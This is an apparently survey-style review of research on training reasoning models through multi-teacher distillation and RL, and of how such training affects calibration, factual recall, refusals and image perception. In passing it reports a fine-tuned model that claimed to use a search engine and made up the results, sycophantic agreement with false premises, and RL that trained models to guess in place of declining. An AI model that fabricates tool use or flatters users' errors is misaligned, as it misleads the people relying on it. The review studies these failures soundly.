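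Another experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on twelve solutions to each puzzle. After RL, it solved 35.2% of the test puzzles within 64 attempts when the solutions came from twelve teachers, and 28.0% when they all came from one. With RL alone, it solved 12.8%. The number of solutions per puzzle can't explain the gap between twelve teachers and one, but the choice of teachers could.

### Variety without several teachers

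Zhang, Wu and Li selected different traces from a single pool to separate the effect of variety from the effect of the choice of teachers. They were interested in *routes*, the sequences of steps that lead to an answer. In the invented trace about multiples of 4 and 6, the route is to add the two counts and subtract the overlap. Another route uses the fact that the pattern repeats every 12 numbers. Each block of 12 contains four multiples of 4 or 6, which gives 32 up to 96, and including 100 brings the total to 33. Rewording the first route would add little variety compared with including this second method.

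Their selection method works without a language model:

1. A program divides each trace into steps and labels them by fixed rules, with types such as computation, verification and backtracking.
2. It turns the labels into a list of numbers, a *fingerprint*, which records how common each type is, which types follow one another and where the trace branches.
3. It groups traces with similar fingerprints and gives each group a share of the training set.
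4. Within each group, it repeatedly picks the trace whose fingerprint is farthest from those it has already picked.

For comparison, the researchers built a uniform set from the traces closest to the average fingerprint. The two sets were the same size, and both students received the same RL.

Varied traces gave better results than uniform ones even when a single model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote the entire pool. Across ten mathematics competitions, the share of problems solved within eight attempts was 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points higher with varied traces, depending on the size of the training set. For OLMo3-7B trained on puzzles, the lead was 16.9 points on puzzle types absent from SFT. The student trained on varied traces solved 1,133 puzzles that the student trained on uniform traces missed, and the reverse was true of only 53.

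These gaps exaggerate the practical benefit, since few developers would choose the most uniform traces. Compared with random selection and several other methods, the varied selection raised average scores by a relative 1.2% to 10.8%, or 0.6 to 5.4 points on a score of 50%. Fingerprints can reflect wording as well as method, because the program derives the labels for most of the datasets from the text itself.

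### Why a less accurate student may have more to learn

Because GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, it needs a mixed group, with some successes and some failures. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that every attempt succeeds and that every attempt fails. The table applies the formula to four invented students, with eight attempts per problem.

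| Chance of solving each problem | Average accuracy | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for half the problems, 0 for the rest | 50% | 0% |
| 0.9 for half, 0.1 for the rest | 50% | 57% |
| 0.8 for half, 0.1 for the rest | 45% | 70% |
| 0.5 for every problem | 50% | 99% |

The first and last students are equally accurate, but RL can learn from almost every problem with the last student and from none with the first. The third student is less accurate than the first two, but RL can learn from more problems with it than with either of them. Mixing teachers could therefore lower a student's accuracy after SFT but raise it after RL, if the student now occasionally solves some problems it used to fail every time.

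Zhang, Wu and Li looked for this effect in OLMo3-7B before RL, using 64 mathematics problems and eight attempts at each. The student trained on varied traces had mixed groups on 35 problems (54.7%), and the student trained on uniform traces had them on 30 (46.9%). The first student was slightly less accurate on average. The difference in mixed groups is in the predicted direction but small enough to be chance. Before SFT, the model had mixed groups on 33 problems. A larger test on puzzles showed a difference in the same direction.

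A larger number of mixed groups also doesn't guarantee better learning, because RL may reinforce a lucky guess or a method that works on only one type of problem. For a more direct test, Zhang, Wu and Li suggest filtering or reweighting the groups so that both students have the same number of mixed ones during RL. If the advantage of varied traces then disappeared, mixed groups would be a likely cause.

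The clearest example of a student that falls behind after SFT but leads after RL comes from telecommunications. *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on the same number of examples, with traces from either one general-purpose teacher or several sources, and then applied RL for 100 steps. TeleMath tests telecom mathematics, and TeleLogs tests whether a model can identify the cause of a network fault. The scores are in per cent.

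| Traces | TeleMath after SFT | TeleMath after RL | TeleLogs after SFT | TeleLogs after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one general teacher | 72.0 | 65.2 | 59.0 | 72.9 |
| several sources | 68.0 | 75.0 | 42.0 | 75.0 |

The student with several sources started behind the student with one teacher, by 4 points on TeleMath and 17 on TeleLogs, and finished ahead on both. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this "cleanly" to teacher diversity, but the two sets of traces also differed in other ways. The single teacher used the same general prompt for every task, while the several-source set had a separate procedure for each type of problem, including calculations that a program reran to check. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite the same results as evidence for these task-specific procedures.

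TeleLogs is an especially weak test of whether varied traces help. In the several-source set, every fault trace follows the same format: it computes the relevant measurements, lists which diagnostic rules apply and derives the answer. These traces may well be less varied than the single teacher's. The student could have improved on TeleLogs by learning a reliable procedure that RL then taught it to carry out more accurately.

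The explanation based on mixed groups therefore remains plausible but unproven. Chen, Du and colleagues didn't test their mixed students after RL, so it is unknown whether students trained on the random mixture of R1 and gpt-oss traces would have caught up. Their result may also depend on their pair of teachers, whereas many of the twelve teachers in the other study came from the same few model families.

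### Accuracy, stability and calibration

Mixing teachers can affect a student's stability and calibration as well as its average accuracy. The student may become more or less *stable* in its style, in its answers when it attempts the same question again, or in its results when training is repeated. Its *calibration*, meaning how closely its confidence matches how often it is right, may change separately.

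Chen, Du and colleagues measured how stable the style of reasoning was. Their correlation of at most 0.8 shows that the mixed student's step types varied between samples. Its answers may not have varied, because a student can reach the same answer by different methods.

In Zhang, Wu and Li's results on MATH-500, the student with one teacher solved 81% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, but only 34% of its individual attempts were correct. The student with twelve teachers solved 83% at least once and got 65% of individual attempts right, so it solved hardly any more problems but was far more consistent. On AIME 2025, the student with twelve teachers also solved more problems at least once, 53% compared with 43%.

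Stability between training runs is harder to judge because most of these comparisons use one run per condition. A difference of a few points could reflect the random order of the training examples, and averaging 16 or 64 attempts by the finished student doesn't remove this uncertainty.

None of these results measures calibration. The RL reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on how confident the student sounds, so a student could become more accurate and still be just as confident when it is wrong.

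### Averaging separate students

Several teachers can contribute to one student without their traces ever appearing in the same training set. Shen and colleagues' method, Merge-of-Thought, trains a separate copy of the student on each teacher's traces for 50 steps. It then averages the parameters of the $K$ copies,

$$\theta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta^{(t,k)},$$

and uses the result as the starting point for the next round. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and the four copies move it to 0.58, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62. The average is 0.60, so the shared change survives. If they move it to 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 instead, the average is still 0.50 and the changes cancel out.

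After up to five rounds, the averaged student beat the one trained on the best single teacher's traces by 1.2 to 2.6 points in all six combinations of student and problem set. It also beat the one trained on the pooled traces every time. These leads amount to about one problem out of the 60 on the two AIME exams. For every method, the researchers reported the saved version of the student that scored best on those exams.

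Shen and colleagues believe that averaging keeps the reasoning the teachers share and removes their quirks. The extra training could also help, since five rounds with four copies take 1,000 steps in total, compared with 250 for the other students. Averaging could also help by limiting how far the student drifts towards any one small dataset. In one comparison, the student trained only on QwQ's traces peaked early and then got worse, while the averaged student held its accuracy for longer. Averaging four copies trained on the same teacher's traces would show how much of the benefit depends on having different teachers.

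### Writing one trace together

Another approach combines teachers within each trace. Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, had three models take part in writing each solution: QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. At every step, each model proposes a continuation of the same partial trace. QwQ-32B then scores the proposals by how probable they make the known right answer. If the answer has $M$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_M$ and $\tau$ is the trace including the proposed step, the score is

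$$S(\tau) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(a_m \mid \tau, a_{<m})\right).$$

Suppose the invented trace so far ends with "25 + 16 = 41". One model proposes "So the answer is 41" and another proposes "12 is a multiple of both". If the right answer, 33, has a probability of 0.05 after the first proposal and 0.6 after the second, the second gets the higher score. The method, called CoRD, keeps the four best partial traces at each step, so a proposal that scores lower at first can survive.

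The researchers compared CoRD with two simpler methods. One chose the best complete trace by the same score, and the other had GPT-5 mini combine complete traces into one. They also ran each method with QwQ-32B as the only teacher, sampled at three temperatures. The student was a 32-billion-parameter model already distilled from R1, which scored 71.6% on AIME 2024 and 53.8% on AIME 2025 before this training. The table shows its percentage accuracy after training on each method's traces.

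| Method | AIME 2024, QwQ only | AIME 2024, three models | AIME 2025, QwQ only | AIME 2025, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choose a complete trace | 74.2 | 75.0 | 62.7 | 62.1 |
| combine complete traces | 11.9 | 12.7 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| write jointly (CoRD) | 75.8 | 79.6 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

Choosing complete traces from three models worked about as well as choosing them from one. Across three student sizes and both exams, using three models gave better results in three of the six cases and worse results in the other three. With CoRD, using three models gave better results in all six, by 1.1 to 5.8 points. Different teachers seem to be more useful when each continues from what the others have written. This also suggests that a trace written by several models can still be good training material.

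Combining finished traces severely harmed the student, even though 91.2% of the combined traces ended in the right answer, compared with 84.8% of the traces chosen whole. GPT-5 mini had condensed the long deliberation into short solutions, and Yun and colleagues attribute the harm to the loss of that deliberation. Their explanation fits evidence from other tests that students learn from how the steps connect.

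CoRD chose steps from QwQ and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B most often in the first 40% of a trace and relied increasingly on Phi-4-reasoning-plus in the last 20%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was one of the worst teachers when it wrote whole traces in Yang and colleagues' comparison, so a poor teacher may still be good at part of the task.

CoRD's scorer has access to the right answer, unlike a student solving a new problem. This helps the scorer find steps that lead to the answer, but may also cause it to remove mistakes that would have shown the student how to recover. Yun and colleagues measured accuracy but not how often students correct errors, so the effect on reflection is unknown.

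Zhang, Wu and Li also tried traces written by several models, but without a scorer. The models took turns continuing a solution in segments of up to 1,024 tokens, and the researchers kept the solutions with correct answers. On a task of working out the final state of a short program, OLMo3-7B solved 33.0% of new problems within 64 attempts after training on 10,000 of these traces and then RL. With 10,000 traces from Qwen3-8B alone, it solved 8.2%. The group included models larger than Qwen3-8B, so the gain may not come from the turn-taking.

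In collective tree search, an earlier form of joint writing, several models explore possible steps together and the search keeps the most promising. Yun and colleagues consider this impractical for long traces because the number of paths grows too quickly. They also tested a tree search that used their own score. It took about twice as long as CoRD, and the resulting student scored 75.8% on AIME 2024 and 66.3% on AIME 2025.

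### Several teachers in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation avoids some of the conflict between teachers because the student writes all the text. When the teachers specialize in different fields, as in *Train4Merge* (2026), only the teacher for the question's field scores each response, though the scores from all the teachers still change the same parameters.

The student needs to start close enough to its teachers for their scores to be useful. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) does this by merging the teachers' parameters. If $\theta_0$ is the model that all the teachers started from and $\theta_i$ is teacher $i$, the student starts at

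$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i(\theta_i - \theta_0).$$

Each difference $\theta_i - \theta_0$ is the change made by a teacher's specialized training, and $\alpha_i$ sets how much of that change the student receives. The method works only for teachers built from the same model, so it could not combine R1 with gpt-oss.

*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also starts from a merged student and reports that merging increases the overlap between student and teachers. It adds a frozen copy of the merged student as another teacher, to keep the student from losing what it already knew. It cites evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain if the specialists are still close to the student.

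*No Pain, More Gain* compared merging with the more common preparation, a short round of SFT. The teachers continued unfinished responses from both kinds of student. They did better with the merged student's text, even when that student was equally accurate or less accurate than the SFT student.

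## How reliable are these models on facts, images and unanswerable questions?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. People also ask these models for facts, show them images and ask them questions that have no answer. A habit of re-examining earlier steps might help with these tasks too, by catching a wrong date or a false assumption in the question. It might also do harm, because a model trained to answer every problem gets little practice in giving up.

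### An early positive result

The first evidence came from the replications of o1. In November 2024, Qin and colleagues in Shanghai fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 10,750 examples in English and Chinese, based on about 5,000 of o1's mathematics solutions that contained reflection. They then tested the model for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, on a part of ChineseFactEval in which each question suggests a false answer. Accuracy rose from 89.70% to 92.65% after fine-tuning. One question implied that the Pearl River was China's second-longest river, and the fine-tuned model named the Yellow River instead.

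The paper's abstract calls this three-point gain in resisting misleading questions significant, but its main text more accurately calls it slight. After training on mathematics traces, the student's accuracy on ChineseFactEval's ordinary questions fell from 69.08% to 62.65%. The group attributed the drop to the longer traces, in which the student sometimes wrote that it was using a search engine and then made up the results. The share of safe responses also fell on one of three safety tests, from 92.0% to 86.5%.

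### Calibration and factual recall

A model that doesn't know a fact can still be useful if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, measured this with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer as the model's answer. The share of the ten responses that gave it served as the model's confidence. The calculation sorts the $n$ questions into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin $B_m$:

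$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them all ten responses agree, so its confidence is 100%, but it gets only 45 right (75%). On the other 40, six of the ten responses agree, so its confidence is 60%, and it gets 20 right (50%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.19. A model that is 30% confident about everything and right 30% of the time has an ECE of zero, so ECE has to be read alongside accuracy.

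The table shows the results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, which the models answered from memory.

| Reasoning model | Reasoning training | ECE of the non-reasoning counterpart | ECE of the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT only | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SFT only | 0.112 | 0.127 |

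Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT alone and RL alone damage calibration, while SFT followed by RL improves it. But only one of the models was trained with both, and its counterpart had the worst calibration of the four to begin with. After training, the model was barely better calibrated than R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

Their accuracy results cover twelve reasoning models. The four trained with SFT and then RL beat their counterparts on both TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. The three trained with RL alone lost 5.6 to 29.9 points on TriviaQA. The five trained with SFT alone lost 0.4 to 9.6 points on the average of the two tests. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did worst of these five, dropping from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA.

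Some points were lost because the model failed to answer. Yao and colleagues used a language model to check wrong answers for *flaw repetition*, in which a model keeps returning to the same faulty idea in its reasoning trace, sometimes until it runs out of space. On TriviaQA, this occurred in 17.9% of wrong answers from the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, 14.7% from DeepMath-Zero and 5.8% from GLM-Z1-32B. Less often, the final answer contradicted the trace. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B settled on Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz group but answered Fred Hager.

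The size of the change to a model's parameters doesn't predict how much accuracy it loses, which weakens the obvious explanation that the loss comes from forgetting during training. Among the models that Yao and colleagues compared, GLM-Z1-32B's parameters changed most, yet it gained 2.7 points on TriviaQA. DeepMath-Zero's changed least, and it lost 20.1 points. Yao and colleagues also claim that the activations of the SFT-only and RL-only models carry less information about uncertainty. Nearly all the figures they give for this are identical to the TriviaQA accuracies, so the figures can't support the claim.

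These were released models from different developers, with different sizes and training data. R1's training also covered factual questions, so its better recall may not come from its reasoning training.

### Why another study found more false statements

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary ones and found that the reasoning models made more false statements or judgments on three tests. One of the pairs they compared was DeepSeek-V3 and R1, but Yao and colleagues had found R1 to be the more accurate of the two.

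Since the models are the same, the difference probably lies in the tests. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test recall of facts. TruthfulQA, one of Li and Ng's tests, uses questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, and in HaluEval the model has to pick the correct answer from two. Long reasoning could help a model retrieve a fact it has only partly memorized, or lead it to a plausible falsehood. The scoring also differs, because a model can avoid an untruthful answer on TruthfulQA by declining to answer, but gets no credit for that in SimpleQA accuracy.

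Distilled students did worse in both studies. Yao and colleagues compared them with base models, and Li and Ng compared them with instruction-tuned ones, so the choice of comparison can't easily explain the decline. The evidence that distillation alone makes small models less factual is stronger than the evidence that RL helps or hurts.

Li and Ng also read 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. They traced most of the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning. This sample shows how R1 fails, but it excludes all cases where reasoning corrected V3's mistakes.

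They blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, the noise in such a training signal, relative to its average, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

which is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 10 when $p$ is 0.01. As in GRPO, a model that always gives the same wrong answer learns nothing from the question. This explains how a false belief can survive RL, but it's less clear why RL would create new ones.

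To reduce false statements, Li and Ng check each sentence of a trace against a reference text. For example, if an attempt reaches the right answer and receives an advantage of +1.73, the tokens in any sentence that contradicts the text receive −1.73 instead. They report that this method produces fewer false statements and better mathematics scores. But they treat phrases such as "Wait" as neutral, so the method does nothing extra to discourage unnecessary reflections.

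### Questions without an answer

A model can also mislead by answering a question it should have declined. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with RL on about 40,000 competition problems. They then gave the models unanswerable questions and instructed them to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. Refusals became much rarer in all four models. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before RL and 8% afterwards.

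In one of their problems, consecutive whole numbers are written on a blackboard, one is erased, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. If the numbers start at 1, the erased number is 7. Without that condition, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, with 37 erased, or from 18 to 52, with 21 erased. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Its algebra was correct, so useful reflection would have had to question that assumption, since rechecking the calculation would only have confirmed the answer.

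The reward explains the loss of refusals. Let $u$ be the share of training problems that are unanswerable, and $p$ the model's chance of solving an answerable one. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, then on average

$$\text{answering earns } (1-u)\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{refusing earns } u.$$

In ordinary RL, $u$ is zero, so refusing earns no reward and a wild guess carries no penalty. With $u = 0.1$, refusing has a higher expected reward than guessing whenever $p$ is below about 0.11.

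Shi and colleagues tried this remedy, replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The table shows percentages for ordinary RL and for RL on the mixed data.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 57 → 50 |
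| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 57 → 47 |

The mixed data lowered scores on four other mathematics tests by at most 5 points. A larger share of unanswerable problems lowered them more. With half the problems unanswerable, Llama's average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 36% to 25%. This is consistent with the formula, because at $u = 0.5$ a model that can't tell the problems apart never does better by answering.

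Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, since refusals also increased on factual questions. But the factual questions were all unanswerable (the answerable ones were mathematical or scientific problems), so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on refusals. The researchers also checked a sample of o3-mini's training problems and judged that about 13% were not properly unanswerable, so RL sometimes rewarded unjustified refusals.

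Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, a group at the University of Texas at Austin, changed the training objective instead of the data. Some recent RL methods drop the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, to get higher reasoning scores. For a token that the trained model makes $r$ times as likely as the starting model did, the usual penalty is $\log r$, which has no upper limit. The group replaced it with

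$$\log\frac{r}{\alpha r + 1 - \alpha},$$

which can't exceed $\log(1/\alpha)$. Suppose training raises the probability of "Wait" at some point from 0.001 to 0.5, so that $r = 500$. The usual penalty is 6.2, while the new one, with $\alpha = 0.8$, is only 0.22. The new penalty still strongly resists large reductions in a token's probability. In this way, the model can adopt new reasoning habits without losing as much of what it knew.

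The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B after GRPO training on mathematics problems. The MATH column gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in four attempts. SelfAware tests whether a model recognizes unanswerable factual questions. The group measured expected calibration error (ECE) on TruthfulQA.

| Training | MATH | SelfAware | TruthfulQA | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 41.0 | 37.2 | 48.9 | 0.102 |
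| RL without a penalty | 61.0 | 24.9 | 35.0 | 0.210 |
| RL with the usual penalty | 51.0 | 35.1 | 48.0 | 0.125 |
| RL with the new penalty | 60.0 | 35.5 | 46.5 | 0.132 |

The new penalty kept nearly all the mathematical gain and most of the original reliability. Results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter model and for two other forms of RL. The scores may be slightly inflated, because the group chose $\alpha$ by comparing scores on these same tests. The method also preserves only abilities the starting model already had. It did not make the 3-billion-parameter model better at recognizing unanswerable questions, whereas Shi and colleagues' training data made refusals far more common.

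This experiment is better evidence about RL and calibration than the comparison of released models, because all the versions start from the same model. In another test without the penalty, the group trained one version only on successful attempts, which raised ECE to 0.190, and another only on failed ones, which raised it to 0.242. Training on failures makes every token in a wrong attempt less likely, including those in correct steps, and this seems to damage calibration the most. The drift penalty in DeepSeek's GRPO may be one reason R1 didn't lose factual accuracy on Yao and colleagues' tests.

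### Reasoning about images

*LLaVA-CoT* (2024), first released as LLaVA-o1, was one of the earliest attempts to apply o1's approach to images. The model summarizes the question, describes the image, reasons towards an answer and states a conclusion, in that fixed order. These stages form a visible chain of thought, but none is designed to re-examine an earlier one.

*Virgo* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to o1. The Renmin University group, which had also worked on STILL-2, fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images, on about 5,000 text-only traces from DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ. The group left the image encoder unchanged. For comparison, it trained other copies of Qwen2-VL on traces about images, generated either by the reasoning model QVQ or by the text-trained model itself. The table shows accuracy in per cent. MathVision contains competition problems with diagrams,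 and MMMU covers 30 academic subjects.

| Model | Training traces | MathVision | MMMU | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72B | none | 26.1 | 64.5 | 35.8 |
| 72B | text only | 38.8 | 64.6 | 45.4 |
| 72B | images, from QVQ | 37.7 | 62.6 | 40.7 |
| 72B | images, from the student | 35.0 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| 7B | none | 16.3 | 54.1 | 25.1 |
| 7B | text only | 24.3 | 47.1 | 28.4 |
| 7B | images, from QVQ | 20.5 | 48.3 | 26.8 |
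| 7B | images, from the student | 23.1 | 50.7 | 30.4 |

The text traces clearly improved visual mathematics, so a student can apply copied deliberation to images even when the traces contained none. They didn't help the larger model on MMMU overall, although its accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 50.3% to 54.7%. The smaller model lost 7 points on MMMU. These results don't show that text is generally better training material than images, because the text and image traces came from different teachers, and Du and colleagues found that many of their image questions tested perception more than reasoning.

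Long reasoning seems to harm models' perception of images. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL, the model all eight were built from. The reasoning models did worse on perception tests at both sizes, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four.

The proposed cause is that the reasoning models pay less attention to the image. These models turn an image into tokens, and their attention weights determine how much they draw on each earlier token when writing the next one. The reasoning models gave less weight to image tokens than the original model did, and more to the instructions. When the researchers lengthened a model's reasoning by steering its activations, the weight on the image fell further, and a model that had correctly identified a gray wall then got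 the question wrong.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. Attention weights always sum to 100%, so the image's share shrinks as text is added. If a model spread its attention evenly, 1,000 image tokens would receive 83% alongside 200 text tokens but 33% alongside 2,000. This dilution can't explain why the instructions gained weight, so some of the shift is probably real. It is less certain that the shift causes the errors. Performance usually rose with a little reasoning before it fell, and the best reasoning length was shorter for perception than for mathematics.

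Liu and colleagues also found that RL alone did less harm to perception than SFT followed by RL. On their own benchmark, the four 7-billion-parameter models trained with RL alone answered 60.3% to 63.3% of perception questions correctly, while the two trained with SFT and then RL answered 55.7% and 59.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches rigid, imitated reasoning. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, however, the one trained with both methods scored between the two trained with RL alone. The models also differed in their training data. Their reasoning on perception questions averaged under 200 tokens, far shorter than an o1-style trace.

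Yao and colleagues found the opposite for facts, where models trained with SFT and then RL did best. Those were large text models from companies with extensive training programs, while the image models were much smaller. The sequence of SFT and RL evidently doesn't determine reliability on its own.

RL can improve a model's scores on image problems even when the training images are useless. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-VL on 2,100 geometry problems. In some versions they replaced every diagram with a blank image or a diagram from another problem, and in another they removed the question text. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four visual mathematics tests with normal images and text.

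| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| RL with normal problems | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| RL with blank images | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| RL with the wrong images | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| RL with the text removed | 42.3 | 53.5 |

The smaller model kept about half of the usual gain, and the larger one kept all of it. Training can help even without the diagram because a model can sometimes reach the right answer from the text or by luck, and RL then rewards that attempt. The 7-billion-parameter model initially solved 9.7% of the geometry problems with blank images. The gains may therefore reflect better reasoning from text or better-formatted answers, neither of which requires closer attention to the picture.

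The trained models still used images. Replacing the images with blank ones at test time lowered the accuracy of the normally trained 7-billion-parameter model from 53.5% to 30.7%. But normal RL raised its accuracy by 5.0 points on questions that gave most of the information in words, and by only 0.8 to 1.7 points on the two kinds that relied most on the diagram. *OPD-Aha* addresses this weakness more directly, using on-policy distillation that compares a teacher's predictions with and without the image.

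### Getting the same question right every time

Today's leading models are far more accurate than these, but they still make occasional mistakes on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 such questions, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. They kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. Each model answered each question six times. If it was right $c$ times, the chance that four of those responses, drawn at random, are all right is

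$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

A model that answered a question correctly five times out of six has an ordinary score of 83% on that question but a consistency score of 33%. Multiplying the consistency scores of the four variants gives the chance of 16 right answers in a row.

The five most consistent models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which requires 16 right answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7%. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly at random, it would have scored only about 70% on the stricter measure. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Asking again would rarely expose such an error, and the model would look confident because it kept giving the same answer.

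Additional reasoning made answers to text questions much more consistent but helped little with visual ones. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and procedural questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. In another 8%, the model solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise, as sycophantic models do. Smaller models sometimes worked out the right result and then gave a different final answer, a mismatch Yao and colleagues also saw in 2025.

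The exam compares finished models whose training combines many methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of imitation. It also doesn't measure calibration. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Without the same figures for correct answers, we can't tell whether any of the models hedge more when they are wrong.
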